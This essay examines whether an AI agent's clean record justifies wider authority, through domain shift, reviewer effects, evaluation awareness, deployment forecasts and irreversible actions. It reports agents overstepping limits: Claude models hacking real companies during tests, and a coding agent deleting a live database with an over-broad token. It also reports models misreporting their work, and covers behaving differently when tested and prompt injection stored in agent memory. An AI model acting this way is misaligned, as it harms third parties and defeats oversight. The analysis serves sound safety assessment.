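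A close resemblance between the new inputs and the old ones doesn't help much either. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) imagine points packed closely along a line, with all the old cases on odd-numbered points and all the new ones on even-numbered points. However close together the points are, the old cases don't show whether the right answer at the even points is yes or no. A program that learns from the old cases gives the same answers at the even points in either situation, so its error rates there add up to 100 percent across the two situations, and in one of them it must be wrong at least half the time. The rule linking inputs to answers is the same for old and new cases, but this doesn't help because no input occurs in both.

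Some overlap between past and new conditions may not be enough either. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner) shows that even under very strong assumptions about how the two are related, the number of cases a learner needs can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. For an agent that reads free text, that set is practically endless.

Some developers try to avoid this problem by training a model to represent old and new inputs in the same way. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a counterexample in which the representations match and the model does well on the old cases but fails on the new ones. So if a vendor says a model is "domain-invariant", the owner still doesn't know how often it will be wrong in Japan.

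These results are about what holds in every possible case, and estimates from unjudged inputs can still work well in many actual ones. Garg and colleagues propose a method that uses the model's own confidence. They set a confidence threshold so that the share of old cases below it equals the old error rate. The share of new cases below that threshold is then the predicted error rate. On various image and text tasks, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. They acknowledge that it must fail under some shifts. For example, it would miss the errors of an agent that doesn't know about the yen, because the agent would be just as confident when it overpaid by a factor of 100.

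### Assuming that the mechanism is the same

An owner who understands why the agent gets refunds right can argue that the same causes will operate in Japan. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, developed a formal way to state such arguments, which they call *transportability*. They observe that researchers writing about generalising results mostly list "threats" and rarely state the assumptions under which a result would carry over.

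Their main example is a medical trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply in New York, where people are older. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the treatment raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points in the young and 30 points in the old. If 30 percent of people in Los Angeles are old, the average benefit there is 16 points. If 60 percent of people in New York are old, and the treatment has the same effect on each age group as in Los Angeles, the average benefit in New York is 22 points.

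Now suppose neither city recorded age, but both recorded how well people speak the language, which varies with age and has no effect on the treatment. The language scores differ between the cities. If they differ only because New Yorkers learn the language earlier in life, and the cities have the same mix of ages, the benefit in New York is still 16 points. If they differ because New Yorkers are older, 16 is wrong. The recorded data fit both explanations, so the analyst has to know why the cities differ to choose the right calculation.

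Pearl and Bareinboim express this knowledge in a *selection diagram*. Arrows run from causes to effects, and a square points to each variable whose mechanism may differ between the two settings. Leaving out a square means assuming that the mechanism is the same in both. If every variable has a square, nothing learned in one setting applies to the other.

For the refund agent, a diagram could run from the customer's order and message to the agent's decision about what the shop owes, then to the payment instruction, and then to the money the customer receives. Another arrow runs from currency to the payment instruction. One square points to currency, because the new customers pay in yen, and another points to the money received, because the payment provider is new. No arrow runs from currency to the agent's decision, and no square points to that decision, so the owner is claiming that the agent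 judges what the shop owes in the same way whatever the currency.

If that claim is right, the old record is evidence about part of the new work. The 500 clean refunds show with 97.5 percent confidence that the agent misjudges what the shop owes at most 0.74 percent of the time. The shop can check the payment step separately, for example with 300 test payments in yen of varied amounts. If all 300 are correct, the error rate for that step is at most 1.2 percent, again with 97.5 percent confidence. Adding the two bounds gives a maximum error rate of about 2 percent for refunds to Japan, although the agent has never made one. This result also depends on Japanese customers returning similar goods for similar reasons and on the test payments going through the same code as real ones.

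The argument fails if currency affects the agent's decisions. An agent used to dollar prices might treat an ordinary refund of 15,000 yen as suspiciously large. The owner can test for this by converting the prices in past orders to yen and checking whether the agent's decisions change. If they do, the diagram needs an arrow from currency to the agent's decision, and the old record no longer supports the 0.74 percent figure for Japan.

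### Assuming a regular drop in accuracy

If systems tend to lose a predictable amount of accuracy in new conditions, the owner could also estimate the agent's future accuracy from its past accuracy, without anyone having to understand the mechanism.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for such a pattern in more than 3,000 models, most of them trained to classify images. They tested each model on new cases from its training conditions and on cases from different conditions, then plotted one accuracy against the other on scales stretched near 0 and 100 percent. In many comparisons the points lay almost exactly on a straight line. The line accounted for 99.7 percent of the variation among 1,060 models tested on one pair of image collections. It accounted for 98.4 percent among 162 models that classified satellite images, where the new images were taken several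 years after the old ones. The fit was looser for photographs of wild animals from cameras in new places, where the line accounted for 88 percent of the variation among models first trained on a large general image collection and 54 percent among the others.

Even when the line was tight, models often did substantially worse in the new conditions, but by an amount one could predict from their old accuracy. To draw the line, someone has to test many models in both settings and know the right answers in each. A shop that is the first to use an agent for yen refunds has no such line, and it can't use one drawn for satellite images instead.

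Miller and colleagues also found a clear exception when they tested models that detect tumours in images of breast tissue. The new images came from a hospital that had supplied none of the training data, and hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. Among models that were 95 percent accurate on images from the familiar hospitals, accuracy on the new hospital's images ranged from about 50 percent, which is no better than chance, to 95 percent. The range was still wide after averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs. Altering the training images in various ways narrowed the range but didn't eliminate it.

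Teney and colleagues report cases in which models that did better in the old conditions did worse in the new ones (*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, 2023). They argue that earlier studies could have missed such cases by testing too narrow a selection of models.

One source of the problem is that the training data and the usual tests don't determine which of several possible rules a model learns. Machine learning researchers call this *underspecification*. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues trained the same model repeatedly, changing only the random numbers used in training. The copies scored almost identically on ordinary test cases but differed much more on cases chosen to test particular weaknesses, such as distorted photographs or eye scans from a type of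 camera absent from the training data.

An agent's record can leave the same kind of gap. Suppose all 500 customers who asked the shop for refunds were entitled to them. An agent that checks the returns policy and an agent that pays anyone who gives a valid order number would have the same perfect record. Their decisions would differ once customers in Japan began sending goods back after the deadline. An owner who relies on a regular drop in accuracy should therefore look for systems that were equally accurate on the old cases but differ on the new ones. If the owner finds such a pair, they can't predict from past accuracy alone which system will do well.

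### Assuming similarity on expert judgement

Often the owner has neither a tested mechanism nor a set of comparable systems, so someone with relevant experience argues that the new conditions are similar enough. Philosophers of science have studied what such an argument needs.

Nancy Cartwright argues that a policy's success in one place supports using it elsewhere only if it would play the same causal role there and the other factors it needs are present. In *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), she and Jeremy Hardie discuss a nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that taught mothers to feed their children better. A similar programme in Bangladesh had little success. One explanation is that in many families there, men did the shopping and mothers-in-law decided how to divide the food. The Indian results were sound, but if that is right, they depended on mothers controlling what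 their children ate, which nobody had needed to record in Tamil Nadu.

Daniel Steel describes a deeper difficulty, the *extrapolator's circle*, in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). Showing that old and new conditions are similar enough requires knowledge of the new ones, but someone who already knows enough to be sure may not need to extrapolate. Steel proposes comparing only the stages of the process where the two settings are likely to differ in ways that matter. For example, an expert on Japanese payments can tell the shop that yen have no subunit without knowing how often the agent will be wrong, and that is reason enough for the owner to check the payment step.

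If an expert says that the two markets are very similar, the owner can ask for a list of the relevant differences, because a general claim of similarity gives the owner nothing to check. If the expert lists only the currency and the provider, a single error with another cause would refute the claim. The owner can ask for the list in writing before any refunds go out, so that nobody can add to it after an error and claim that the argument was right all along.

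Assuming that new conditions resemble old ones can be unreliable, as hospitals learned from a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software company Epic had supplied the model to hundreds of American hospitals, along with favourable figures for its accuracy. In 2021, Wong and colleagues published an independent test that compared the model's scores with records of which patients developed sepsis during past admissions to the University of Michigan's hospital. The model distinguished those patients from others much less well than Epic's figures suggested, missing most of them and raising many false alarms. Epic released a revised version in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. The 2021 results describe the old version, so the revised one needs its own test.

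### Agents with new tools and surroundings

Most of the experiments so far involve models that classify images or score patients. Moving a language-model agent to another organisation usually changes more than moving one of these models, because the agent's results also depend on the tools it calls, the permissions it has and the documents it reads. A selection diagram for such a move would start with a square, marking a possible difference, at nearly every step, and the owner would have to justify removing each one.

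An agent's surroundings can also change without anyone moving it. Shajari gives the example of a trading agent that its owner has tested under stated assumptions about price swings, ease of buying and selling, market data quality and how orders are carried out. A severe market disruption can break those assumptions while the model, strategy and tools stay the same. Shajari proposes that the agent's authority should then shrink automatically, perhaps to smaller trades, trades that a person approves, or recommendations only. This works only if someone has written the assumptions down and something measures whether they still hold. A shop could record that it tested its agent with one payment provider and stop automatic refunds whenever the provider changes.

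### Sample, restrict or decline

If someone can judge the new cases soon and mistakes would do little harm, the most useful step is to collect a small sample in the new conditions. The shop could draw refund requests from Japan at random, have the agent propose a refund for each in shadow operation, where its proposals have no effect, and have an employee work out the correct amount independently. If the proposals include the exact payment instructions and the provider can check them in a test mode, 59 correct cases in a row would show with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 5 percent, and 299 would show that it is below 1 percent. These figures assume that the sample resembles future refunds, but not that Japan resembles the old market. If the sample reveals the yen fault and a programmer fixes it, the corrected agent needs a new sample, as Lonkar requires for every update.

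*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) examines systems that return a list of plausible answers when unsure. It calculates how many judged cases are needed to ensure that the list contains the right answer at a stated rate for each possible answer, not just on average. In the paper's experiments, systems with a good average sometimes failed severely for particular answers. Suppose there are ten possible answers, and each must be on the list at least 90 percent of the time when it is correct. At 95 percent confidence, the paper's method needs at least 57 judged cases per answer, or 570 in all, before it can leave any answer off the list. Making the cut-off for including an answer twice as precise takes about four times as many cases. Unjudged cases cannot replace judged ones, however many there are, unless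 the system's owner adds an assumption about how the new conditions differ from the old.

When the evidence supports only part of the work, it makes sense to limit the agent's authority to that part. In the diagram for refunds, the old record is evidence of how well the agent decides what the shop owes, but not of how well it makes the payment. The owner could let the agent decide the amount on its own and have an employee enter the yen payment until the shop has tested the agent on that step.

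Sometimes the owner should not give the agent authority. Suppose Japanese law lets customers return certain goods, but the shop's policy doesn't mention this right and nobody at the shop knows about it. An employee who checks the agent's proposals against the policy would mark wrong refusals as correct, so checking more proposals would only make the owner more confident in a false result. The shop can't find out how often the agent is wrong until someone who knows the law can check the proposals.

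## When the grant itself changes how the system behaves

The methods so far allow for changes in the mix of cases and the conditions around them, but they assume that the agent always responds to a given case in the same way. A grant of authority can make that assumption false. After the owner grants it, nobody corrects the agent any more, the agent can take actions it could not take before, and it may be able to tell that the testing is over.

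### Losing the reviewer's corrections

The earlier remedy for a reviewer who improves proposals was to judge each one as it stood before review. That works only if reviewing one proposal doesn't affect the next. Many agents keep notes or see the history of a case, so correcting one proposal can prevent an error in a later one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that every new product listing brings 20 refunds and that the agent misreads the returns policy on 5 percent of listings. Under review, an employee corrects the first wrong refund, the correction goes into the agent's notes, and the other 19 come out right. The error rate of the unedited proposals is

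0.05 × 1/20 = 0.25%.

Without review, the agent gets all 20 wrong and the error rate is 5 percent, 20 times as high. The shop underestimated this rate even though it stored every proposal properly.

Shadow operation can have the same flaw. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026), a survey of programs that rely on predictions, says that shadow operation can test what a system proposes and how fast it is. But if the situations the system meets depend on its own earlier actions, the owner needs further assumptions, for example about a replay of old cases or a small live trial. While the agent runs in shadow at the shop, an employee's correct refund is the one that goes through, so the agent always starts the next case from a correct state.

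The owner may find a warning sign in the log. In the example, all the errors fall on the first refund for a listing, which suggests that the agent's accuracy on later refunds depends partly on the corrections. To test this, the owner can replay past refunds in order without the corrections, let the agent keep its own mistaken notes, and see whether the errors spread to later refunds.

Approval also has value beyond catching particular errors. Shajari observes that organisations can tolerate giving employees wide discretion because employees are constrained by supervision, separation of duties, professional obligations and the prospect of losing their jobs. Some of these constraints have a software equivalent, such as approval by a second party. An agent has no career to lose, so an owner who drops approval removes one of the few controls on employees that also apply to agents.

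### New actions and the people they attract

A new tool adds more than one new action, because the agent can combine it with the tools it already has. Four tools allow 4³ = 64 sequences of three steps, and five allow 125. None of the 61 new sequences appear in the agent's record. Most will be pointless or harmless, but if an agent that can read order histories is also allowed to email anyone, it can send one customer's address to another, although neither permission looks dangerous alone. The safety proof by Zhang and Zhang limits each effect an agent can have, but leaves open whether information can flow between effects that the user permitted separately.

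An agent can also store an attacker's text in its memory as a rule to follow. A malicious message that had no effect on one refund might then affect how the agent handles another weeks later, after the owner has widened its permissions. Zhang and Zhang argue that evidence of an agent's competence does not establish that it resists planted instructions.

Greater authority also gives people more reason to plant deceptive messages. Suppose such a message gets a wrong $40 refund past the agent 30 percent of the time, and an employee stops nine in ten of those refunds. An attempt is then worth 0.03 × $40 = $1.20 to a fraudster. If each attempt costs $2 in time and discarded accounts, few people will bother. Without the employee, an attempt is worth $12. If one request in 20 then becomes such an attempt, the shop's error rate rises by 0.05 × 30% = 1.5 percentage points. These errors come from a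 type of case that may never have occurred among the 500 refunds.

This argument rests on incentives and made-up figures, and real fraudsters may be slower or quicker to notice. Reweighting still fails here because it takes the new mix of cases as given, while attackers choose their cases and will choose the ones the agent gets wrong. The owner can estimate the 30 percent by paying people to attack the agent under the proposed permissions. It is much harder to estimate in advance how many outsiders will try.

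### When a system can tell a test from real operation

Shajari's tests of validity and applicability don't allow for an agent that can distinguish evaluation from operation and behaves differently in each. Evidence from evaluating such an agent can be authentic, current and "in-regime" (collected within the stated operating conditions) and still make the agent look better than it will be in operation. This can happen even when the evaluator is honest and the log is secure.

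Shajari suggests a possible third condition, *ρ*(*e*, *q*, *X*ₜ), which would hold only if evidence *e* is representative for the requested action *q* in the current state *X*ₜ. Because the condition depends on the action and the authority, the same 500 refunds might satisfy it for another $30 refund but not for closing an account. If nobody can establish that the evidence is representative, it counts as insufficient. Shajari has neither built nor tested this, and he doesn't say how to compute *ρ*, so the premise that past evidence is representative remains unsupported for now.

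A small calculation shows how much could depend on it. Suppose an agent recognises a share *d* of tests and never errs in those, but errs at rate *r* in the rest and in real operation. The tests then show an error rate of (1 − *d*)*r*. After 500 clean tests, that product is at most 0.6 percent, so *r* is at most 0.6%/(1 − *d*):

| Share of tests the agent recognises | Upper bound on errors in real operation |
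|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 6% |
| 99% | 60% |
| 100% | No bound |

The arithmetic is the same as for a reviewer who misses errors. It assumes the worst case, in which the agent acts on everything it recognises. The shop's 500 refunds were real, but the table would also apply to them if the agent could tell that an employee was checking and behaved differently because of it.

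### How often models recognise tests

Researchers call the ability to recognise a test *evaluation awareness*. Concern about it grew in September 2025, when OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported on training models to avoid covert actions. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), the training reduced the observed covert behaviour but also made the models more aware of their situation. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models noticing the tests. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) adds that explicit reasoning about being evaluated can reduce covert actions in such tests, and that removing this reasoning can increase them.

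*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. It showed 12 models a total of 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model to tell which was which. The main score is the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each of the three commercial families the newest model scored highest. Such scores depend partly on the transcripts chosen. Among the real ones, differences between the models that wrote them accounted for 11 percent of the variation in how test-like they seemed.

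Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, since a model that can't detect something when asked about it is unlikely to notice it unasked. The limit holds only if the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. The scores also don't show whether a model would act on what it noticed.

One could instead watch for models that mention being tested. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that Beam did so at similar rates in safety tests and in live traffic, except in a test of attempts to talk the model out of its rules. The report notes that silence is not evidence that a model is unaware. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) supports this caution. In six open models, an internal signal separated benchmark questions from real chat messages with a score above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9 percent of each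 model's outputs contained no sign of awareness, and the signal barely predicted which outputs did (the correlation stayed below 0.19). The signal may partly reflect differences in style between benchmark questions and chat messages.

Evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *SayDo* (2026) tests models that control robots, on tasks that include hazards. Among episodes with visible reasoning, models suspected a test in 19 percent of those with a single exchange and 6 percent of those where they acted step by step and saw the results. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, behaved unsafely in 24 percent of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39 percent of the others. It may have behaved better because it suspected a test, or because those episodes contained more obvious hazards. *SayDo* found no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes. In one episode,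 a model reasoned that refusing to pour a liquid might be the correct answer to a simulated test, but decided that the test probably required pouring it, and did so.

### Forecasts from replayed conversations

If a system can recognise obvious tests, evaluators can test it on real work instead. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They used the share of replies containing misbehaviour to forecast the new model's rate of misbehaviour after release. The study drew on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

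When asked to classify transcripts, GPT-5.2 rarely labelled the replayed conversations as tests. The rate was close to the 5.38 percent for live conversations, whereas for transcripts from traditional tests it was 98.9 to 100 percent (the last rows of the table above).

The forecasts were informative but rough. Most fell within a factor of two to five of the rate users later encountered, and across 60 comparisons forecast and actual rates were strongly correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. The model used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, and it did this 35.2 times per 100,000 conversations, when the forecast was 1.7. Overall, the method did no better than assuming that every rate would stay as it was under the previous model. But among the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by at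 least half, its forecast was closer than that assumption in eight.

An owner who can tolerate a 1 percent error rate would need a forecast of 0.2 percent to allow for an actual rate five times the forecast, and a forecast below 0.05 percent to allow for an underestimate as large as the worst one.

Williams and colleagues trace most of the large errors to differences between the replay and the live system. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Agents with tools are harder to replay because their next step depends on files and services that have since changed. The researchers had another model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' coding work. At first, a model asked to pick the real record from a pair chose the imitation 11.6 percent of the time. That rose to 49.5 percent after the imitating model received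 the original records, the matching code and other aids, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

All of these replays test a new model on an old job. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence of robustness to step changes in what a model can do, and granting new permissions is such a change. Replays are also likely to miss rare disasters. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a replay of one million.

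### When the assumed conditions were false

Comparing tests with real operation also requires knowing which of the two each record came from. In July 2026 it emerged that Anthropic had been wrong about this. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes tests in which the prompt told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. The connection was open because of a misunderstanding with the partner that built the tests, and in six runs models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic found the six in a review of 141,006 runs. *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (Reuters, 2026) reports that two of the organisations did not know about the activity until Anthropic contacted them.

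In all 141,006 runs a model could have obtained internet access, but in most of them it may never have come near a real target, so the ratio of six to 141,006 is not an error rate.

The three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real and carried on, Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but concluded that it was still in a simulation, and an internal research model stopped. In July, Anthropic inferred that the models had mostly acted on a false belief, and judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models.

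In a later assessment, Anthropic withdrew much of that, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. Researchers had restarted the models partway through the recorded runs and edited the evidence they saw. Clearer signs that the situation was real made Mythos 5 more willing to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model continued in most of its restarts, so its original stop may have been luck. Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when there were clues that nobody had authorised it. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to reasoning biased towards whatever let the task continue.

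The first count was also incomplete because the July search had missed some transcripts, including those of a fourth incident from January 2026. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

Anyone who had used these runs as evidence would have wrongly labelled them "isolated simulation". A shop could make the same mistake with a payment key it believes is in test mode. Whoever keeps the record should check such conditions directly, for example by trying to reach an outside address from the test machine, because neither the prompt nor the agent's account of its surroundings proves what they are.

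### What further clean operations are worth

Some conclude from all this that a longer clean record adds almost no support for a high-stakes grant. If a system behaves well whenever it recognises a test or a reviewer, it can complete another thousand clean operations regardless of what it would do with real power. Newer models recognise tests more often, and a model that doesn't mention a test may still have recognised it. Better test design may not help either. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, separates clues in the test environment from clues in the task. Developers can remove the first kind, but the second may be unavoidable. Many of the risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform, so a model has good reason to suspect that any such task is a test.

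Others see evaluation awareness as one more source of shift, which researchers can measure and reduce. When tests replayed conversations, models suspected a test about as often as they did in live traffic. The misconduct in the Anthropic incidents also appeared in simulation. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time, so a suitable test could have revealed the problem. Anthropic's tests before release gave no warning because none had paired mixed signs of simulation and reality with a task that had no permitted solution. But the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so their 30 percent rate may not carry over to real systems.

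To help decide between these views, the owner could give the agent two otherwise identical versions of the same cases, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary work, and compare the error rates. About 600 cases in each version give an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 1 percent to 3 percent. If the rates match, recognising a test probably makes little difference for that kind of work. *Xeno-Interpretability* notes that detecting a test and acting on that knowledge can vary partly independently, so a high detection score can't replace this experiment.

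Forecasts offer a second check. If realistic tests keep predicting the live error rate after each increase in authority, the owner can measure the gap between test and live behavior and allow for it. If the forecasts get worse as the stakes rise, the pessimists are right about the cases that matter most. OpenAI's results support the optimistic view for ordinary conversation with fixed permissions, but they don't cover increases in authority.

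Until such evidence exists, the owner can limit the claim to what the record covers. *The Evaluation Differential* proposes an audit that does this and produces a restricted safety claim instead of a score. For the shop, the claim might be that the agent errs on fewer than 1 percent of domestic refunds when an employee reviews them. The shop could drop the review condition after a trial without employee review, with the refunds checked independently afterwards, because a wrong refund costs little. For permanent account closures, mistakes in a live trial would permanently close real customers' accounts, and an agent could easily tell a staged closure from a real one if no real customer ever replied.

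## Actions that cannot be undone

An *irreversible action*, such as permanently closing a customer's account, is one whose harm nobody can undo or compensate for at an acceptable cost once it has taken effect. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that build and test software, ranks reversibility above every other criterion for deciding what to automate, because it "converts an error into a cost". When an action can't be reversed, the owner depends much more on the agent being right the first time.

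### Degrees of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, divide the actions of AI agents into five classes. All but R0 change something:

| Class | What recovery takes | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Looking up an order |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put back a saved earlier state by itself, and no outsider has seen the change | Editing an internal note |
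| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Refunding too little, then paying the difference |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Locking staff out of the payment system |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Emailing one customer's address to another |

Under the suggested policy, an agent may take R0 actions freely and R1 actions if it reports them afterwards. It needs approval or an agreed budget for R2 actions, and separate approval for each R3 action. It may never take an R4 action on its own authority.

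The classes cover recovery but not severity. An R2 action can do serious harm before the compensation arrives, while an R4 action can be trivial, such as thanking a customer by email. The owner therefore has to judge separately how bad a mistake would be.

An action's class also depends on what the shop has set up beforehand. Closing an account is R4 if the shop keeps no copy of the data, but may be R1 if it keeps one. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration: a complete record of the earlier state exists, the agent can write that state back without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A log of deleted orders may meet only the first condition.

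People can easily disagree about whether a case meets these conditions. Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help label 536 agent tools, and put 115 of the 203 tools that have any effect in R4. Sufi then reviewed 150 of the labels, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system proposed. Of the 31 tools labelled R1, he agreed with one and rated the other 30 as harder to undo. Because his review wasn't independent, it doesn't settle which labels are right, but it gives an owner reason to be wary of relying only on a vendor's claim that an action is restorable.

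### Recoveries that did not work

Waghmare and Sufi also tried out specific ways of undoing an agent's work. Several removed the mistake but did other damage:

- **Files.** An agent edited a file and a colleague later edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work in all four tests. Merging the versions kept it, but when both had changed the same line, the merge procedure left the decision to a person.
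- **Databases.** An agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its original state, but the new row was gone. In another test, the command to cancel a change came too late because the database had already made the change final.
- **Code history.** In Git, which tracks versions of code, the documented undo restored the files but lost the markers of a merge in progress. When a colleague had committed later work, the undo took the colleague's commit off the top of the history and left the agent's in place.
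- **Unsaved drafts.** An agent closed a browser tab that contained a draft. Reopening the tab brought back plain text in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Drafts in a formatted-text editor disappeared in all three.

Waghmare and Sufi chose these small, artificial examples to test particular claims, so the results don't show how often recovery fails in practice. But the database test shows that the obvious way to check an undo procedure, comparing the state before the action with the state after the undo, can miss a failure. The two states matched perfectly even though somebody's work was missing, so the owner should test recovery after other people have carried on working.

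### A database deleted in nine seconds

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports founder Jer Crane's account that a single call to the cloud provider Railway removed the database and its backups in nine seconds. Rental firms lost reservations, and some couldn't find the records of customers who were arriving to collect cars.

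The agent had been working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, the agent hit a credentials problem and tried to fix it with an access token that was meant for a limited purpose but gave broad permissions. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, adds that Railway's interface required no confirmation and that the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data. The company fell back on a three-month-old copy and rebuilt bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. These early reports rely mainly on Crane's account and don't establish how much data PocketOS lost in the end.

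The agent later wrote that it had guessed instead of checking. As Anthropic found with its own incidents, a model's account of its reasons is weak evidence of what caused its behaviour. The agent's permissions are easier to verify, and they allowed the deletion. Jarmak, who discusses what appears to be the same incident, concludes that no credential within an agent's reach should allow deleting backups, rewriting them or shortening their retention period. This includes indirect routes, such as another service that will act on the agent's behalf. She recommends attempting the forbidden action with the agent's own credentials and confirming that the system blocks it.

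No record of past coding tasks, however long, would have covered this case. The agent's token allowed it to delete things, but nobody had asked it to, so nobody had a reason to check whether its record justified that permission.

### Why a small clean record supports less

The objection to relying on a thin count for irreversible actions combines four arguments, each of which holds only under certain conditions.

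The tolerable error rate may be far lower than the record can confirm. Suppose a company deletes 10,000 customer records a year and can accept one wrongful deletion in ten years, which is 1 in 100,000. By the earlier bound for clean records, showing that a system meets this rate takes about 300,000 clean deletions, or thirty years of work. A record of 500 clean deletions is compatible with as many as 60 wrongful deletions a year.

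Small risks also add up, as Shu and Wei (2026) point out in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*. Even at an error rate of 1 in 100,000, the company has about a 10 percent chance of at least one wrongful deletion within a year and a 63 percent chance within ten years.

Handling more deletions doesn't necessarily shorten the proof. If the company doubles its volume but still accepts only one loss in ten years, the tolerable loss rate per deletion halves and the proof still takes thirty years. It can take less time if the company can accept more losses as it grows, or can test the agent on old cases much faster than new ones arrive. Otherwise, as Jarmak says of rare and severe failures, the deployment may never collect enough observations, and the agent's record can't justify the authority even if it shows no losses.

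An error count also doesn't measure how much each error costs. Suppose one agent gets 1 percent of its actions wrong and loses $10 each time, while another gets 0.1 percent wrong and loses $10,000 each time. The second agent makes fewer errors, but it loses an average of $10 per action, compared with 10 cents for the first.

This matters less if something limits the loss from any one action, because the expected loss per action is then at most the error bound multiplied by the cap. For the shop's bound of 0.6 percent:

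| Cap on the loss from one action | Highest expected loss per action | Over 10,000 actions |
|---:|---:|---:|
| $50 | $0.30 | $3,000 |
| $50,000 | $300 | $3 million |

Even the $300 may be too low. The 0.6 percent comes from 500 ordinary refunds, and an agent that handles those well may be much worse at deciding a $50,000 claim.

An agent's good results on reversible work may also depend on mistakes being fixed afterward. Suppose the agent gets 5 percent of its updates to customer accounts wrong at the first attempt, but the agent or an employee notices and fixes 49 out of every 50 mistakes. Only 0.1 percent of the accounts end up wrong. If the agent makes mistakes equally often when it closes accounts permanently, none of them can be fixed, and the error rate is 5 percent, fifty times as high. The record would not hide this difference if it scored every first attempt, including those that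 someone later reversed or repeated. *Designing for Doubt* (2026), which argues that agents should sometimes decline to act, notes that an early irreversible step can also limit how later mistakes can be corrected.

Monitoring can't undo losses that occur before an error is found. With refunds, the owner can grant authority, watch the results and withdraw the authority if errors appear. But if the agent permanently closes 30 accounts a day and the first complaint takes ten days to arrive, 300 closures will already have taken effect. Monitoring is still useful if the owner can bear those losses, or if closures are delayed long enough to find the errors.

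### The value of waiting

An owner who knows the agent's error rate can still decide badly by comparing acting now only with never acting, and not with waiting. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analysed irreversible choices made before better information arrives. Acting early gives up the chance to use that information. Economists call the value of keeping the choice open *option value*.

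Suppose the agent is right 90 percent of the time when it labels an account fraudulent, and that a courier's investigation will settle the matter within a month. Closing a fraudster's account now saves the shop $40 during that month and $200 afterwards. Closing an honest customer's account costs $1,000 in lost business. The expected gains, compared with never closing the account, are:

- close now: 0.9 × $240 − 0.1 × $1,000 = $116;
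- wait, and close only if the courier confirms the fraud: 0.9 × $200 = $180.

Waiting is worth $64 more to the owner than closing the account now, even though closing now looks worthwhile on its own. The advantage comes entirely from the investigation. Closing the account a month later without learning anything would be worth only 0.9 × $200 − 0.1 × $1,000 = $80, so the information is worth $100 to an owner who can still choose whether to close it.

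Closing an account now is therefore better than waiting only if the agent is right more than 96 percent of the time, although it is better than never closing the account if the agent is right more than 81 percent of the time. If the shop could reopen a wrongly closed account at a total cost of $50, closing now would be better than waiting if the agent were right more than 56 percent of the time.

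*Metis AI* (2026), a paper on digital tasks that resist automation, argues that systems built to maximise expected value commit too early because they treat a decision as a one-off calculation. The example supports the criticism of one-off calculations, but maximising expected value gives the right answer here once waiting is included as an option. *Metis AI* also cites the philosopher Hans Jonas, who thought that irreversible decisions call for giving extra weight to catastrophic outcomes. Option value alone doesn't justify that stronger principle.

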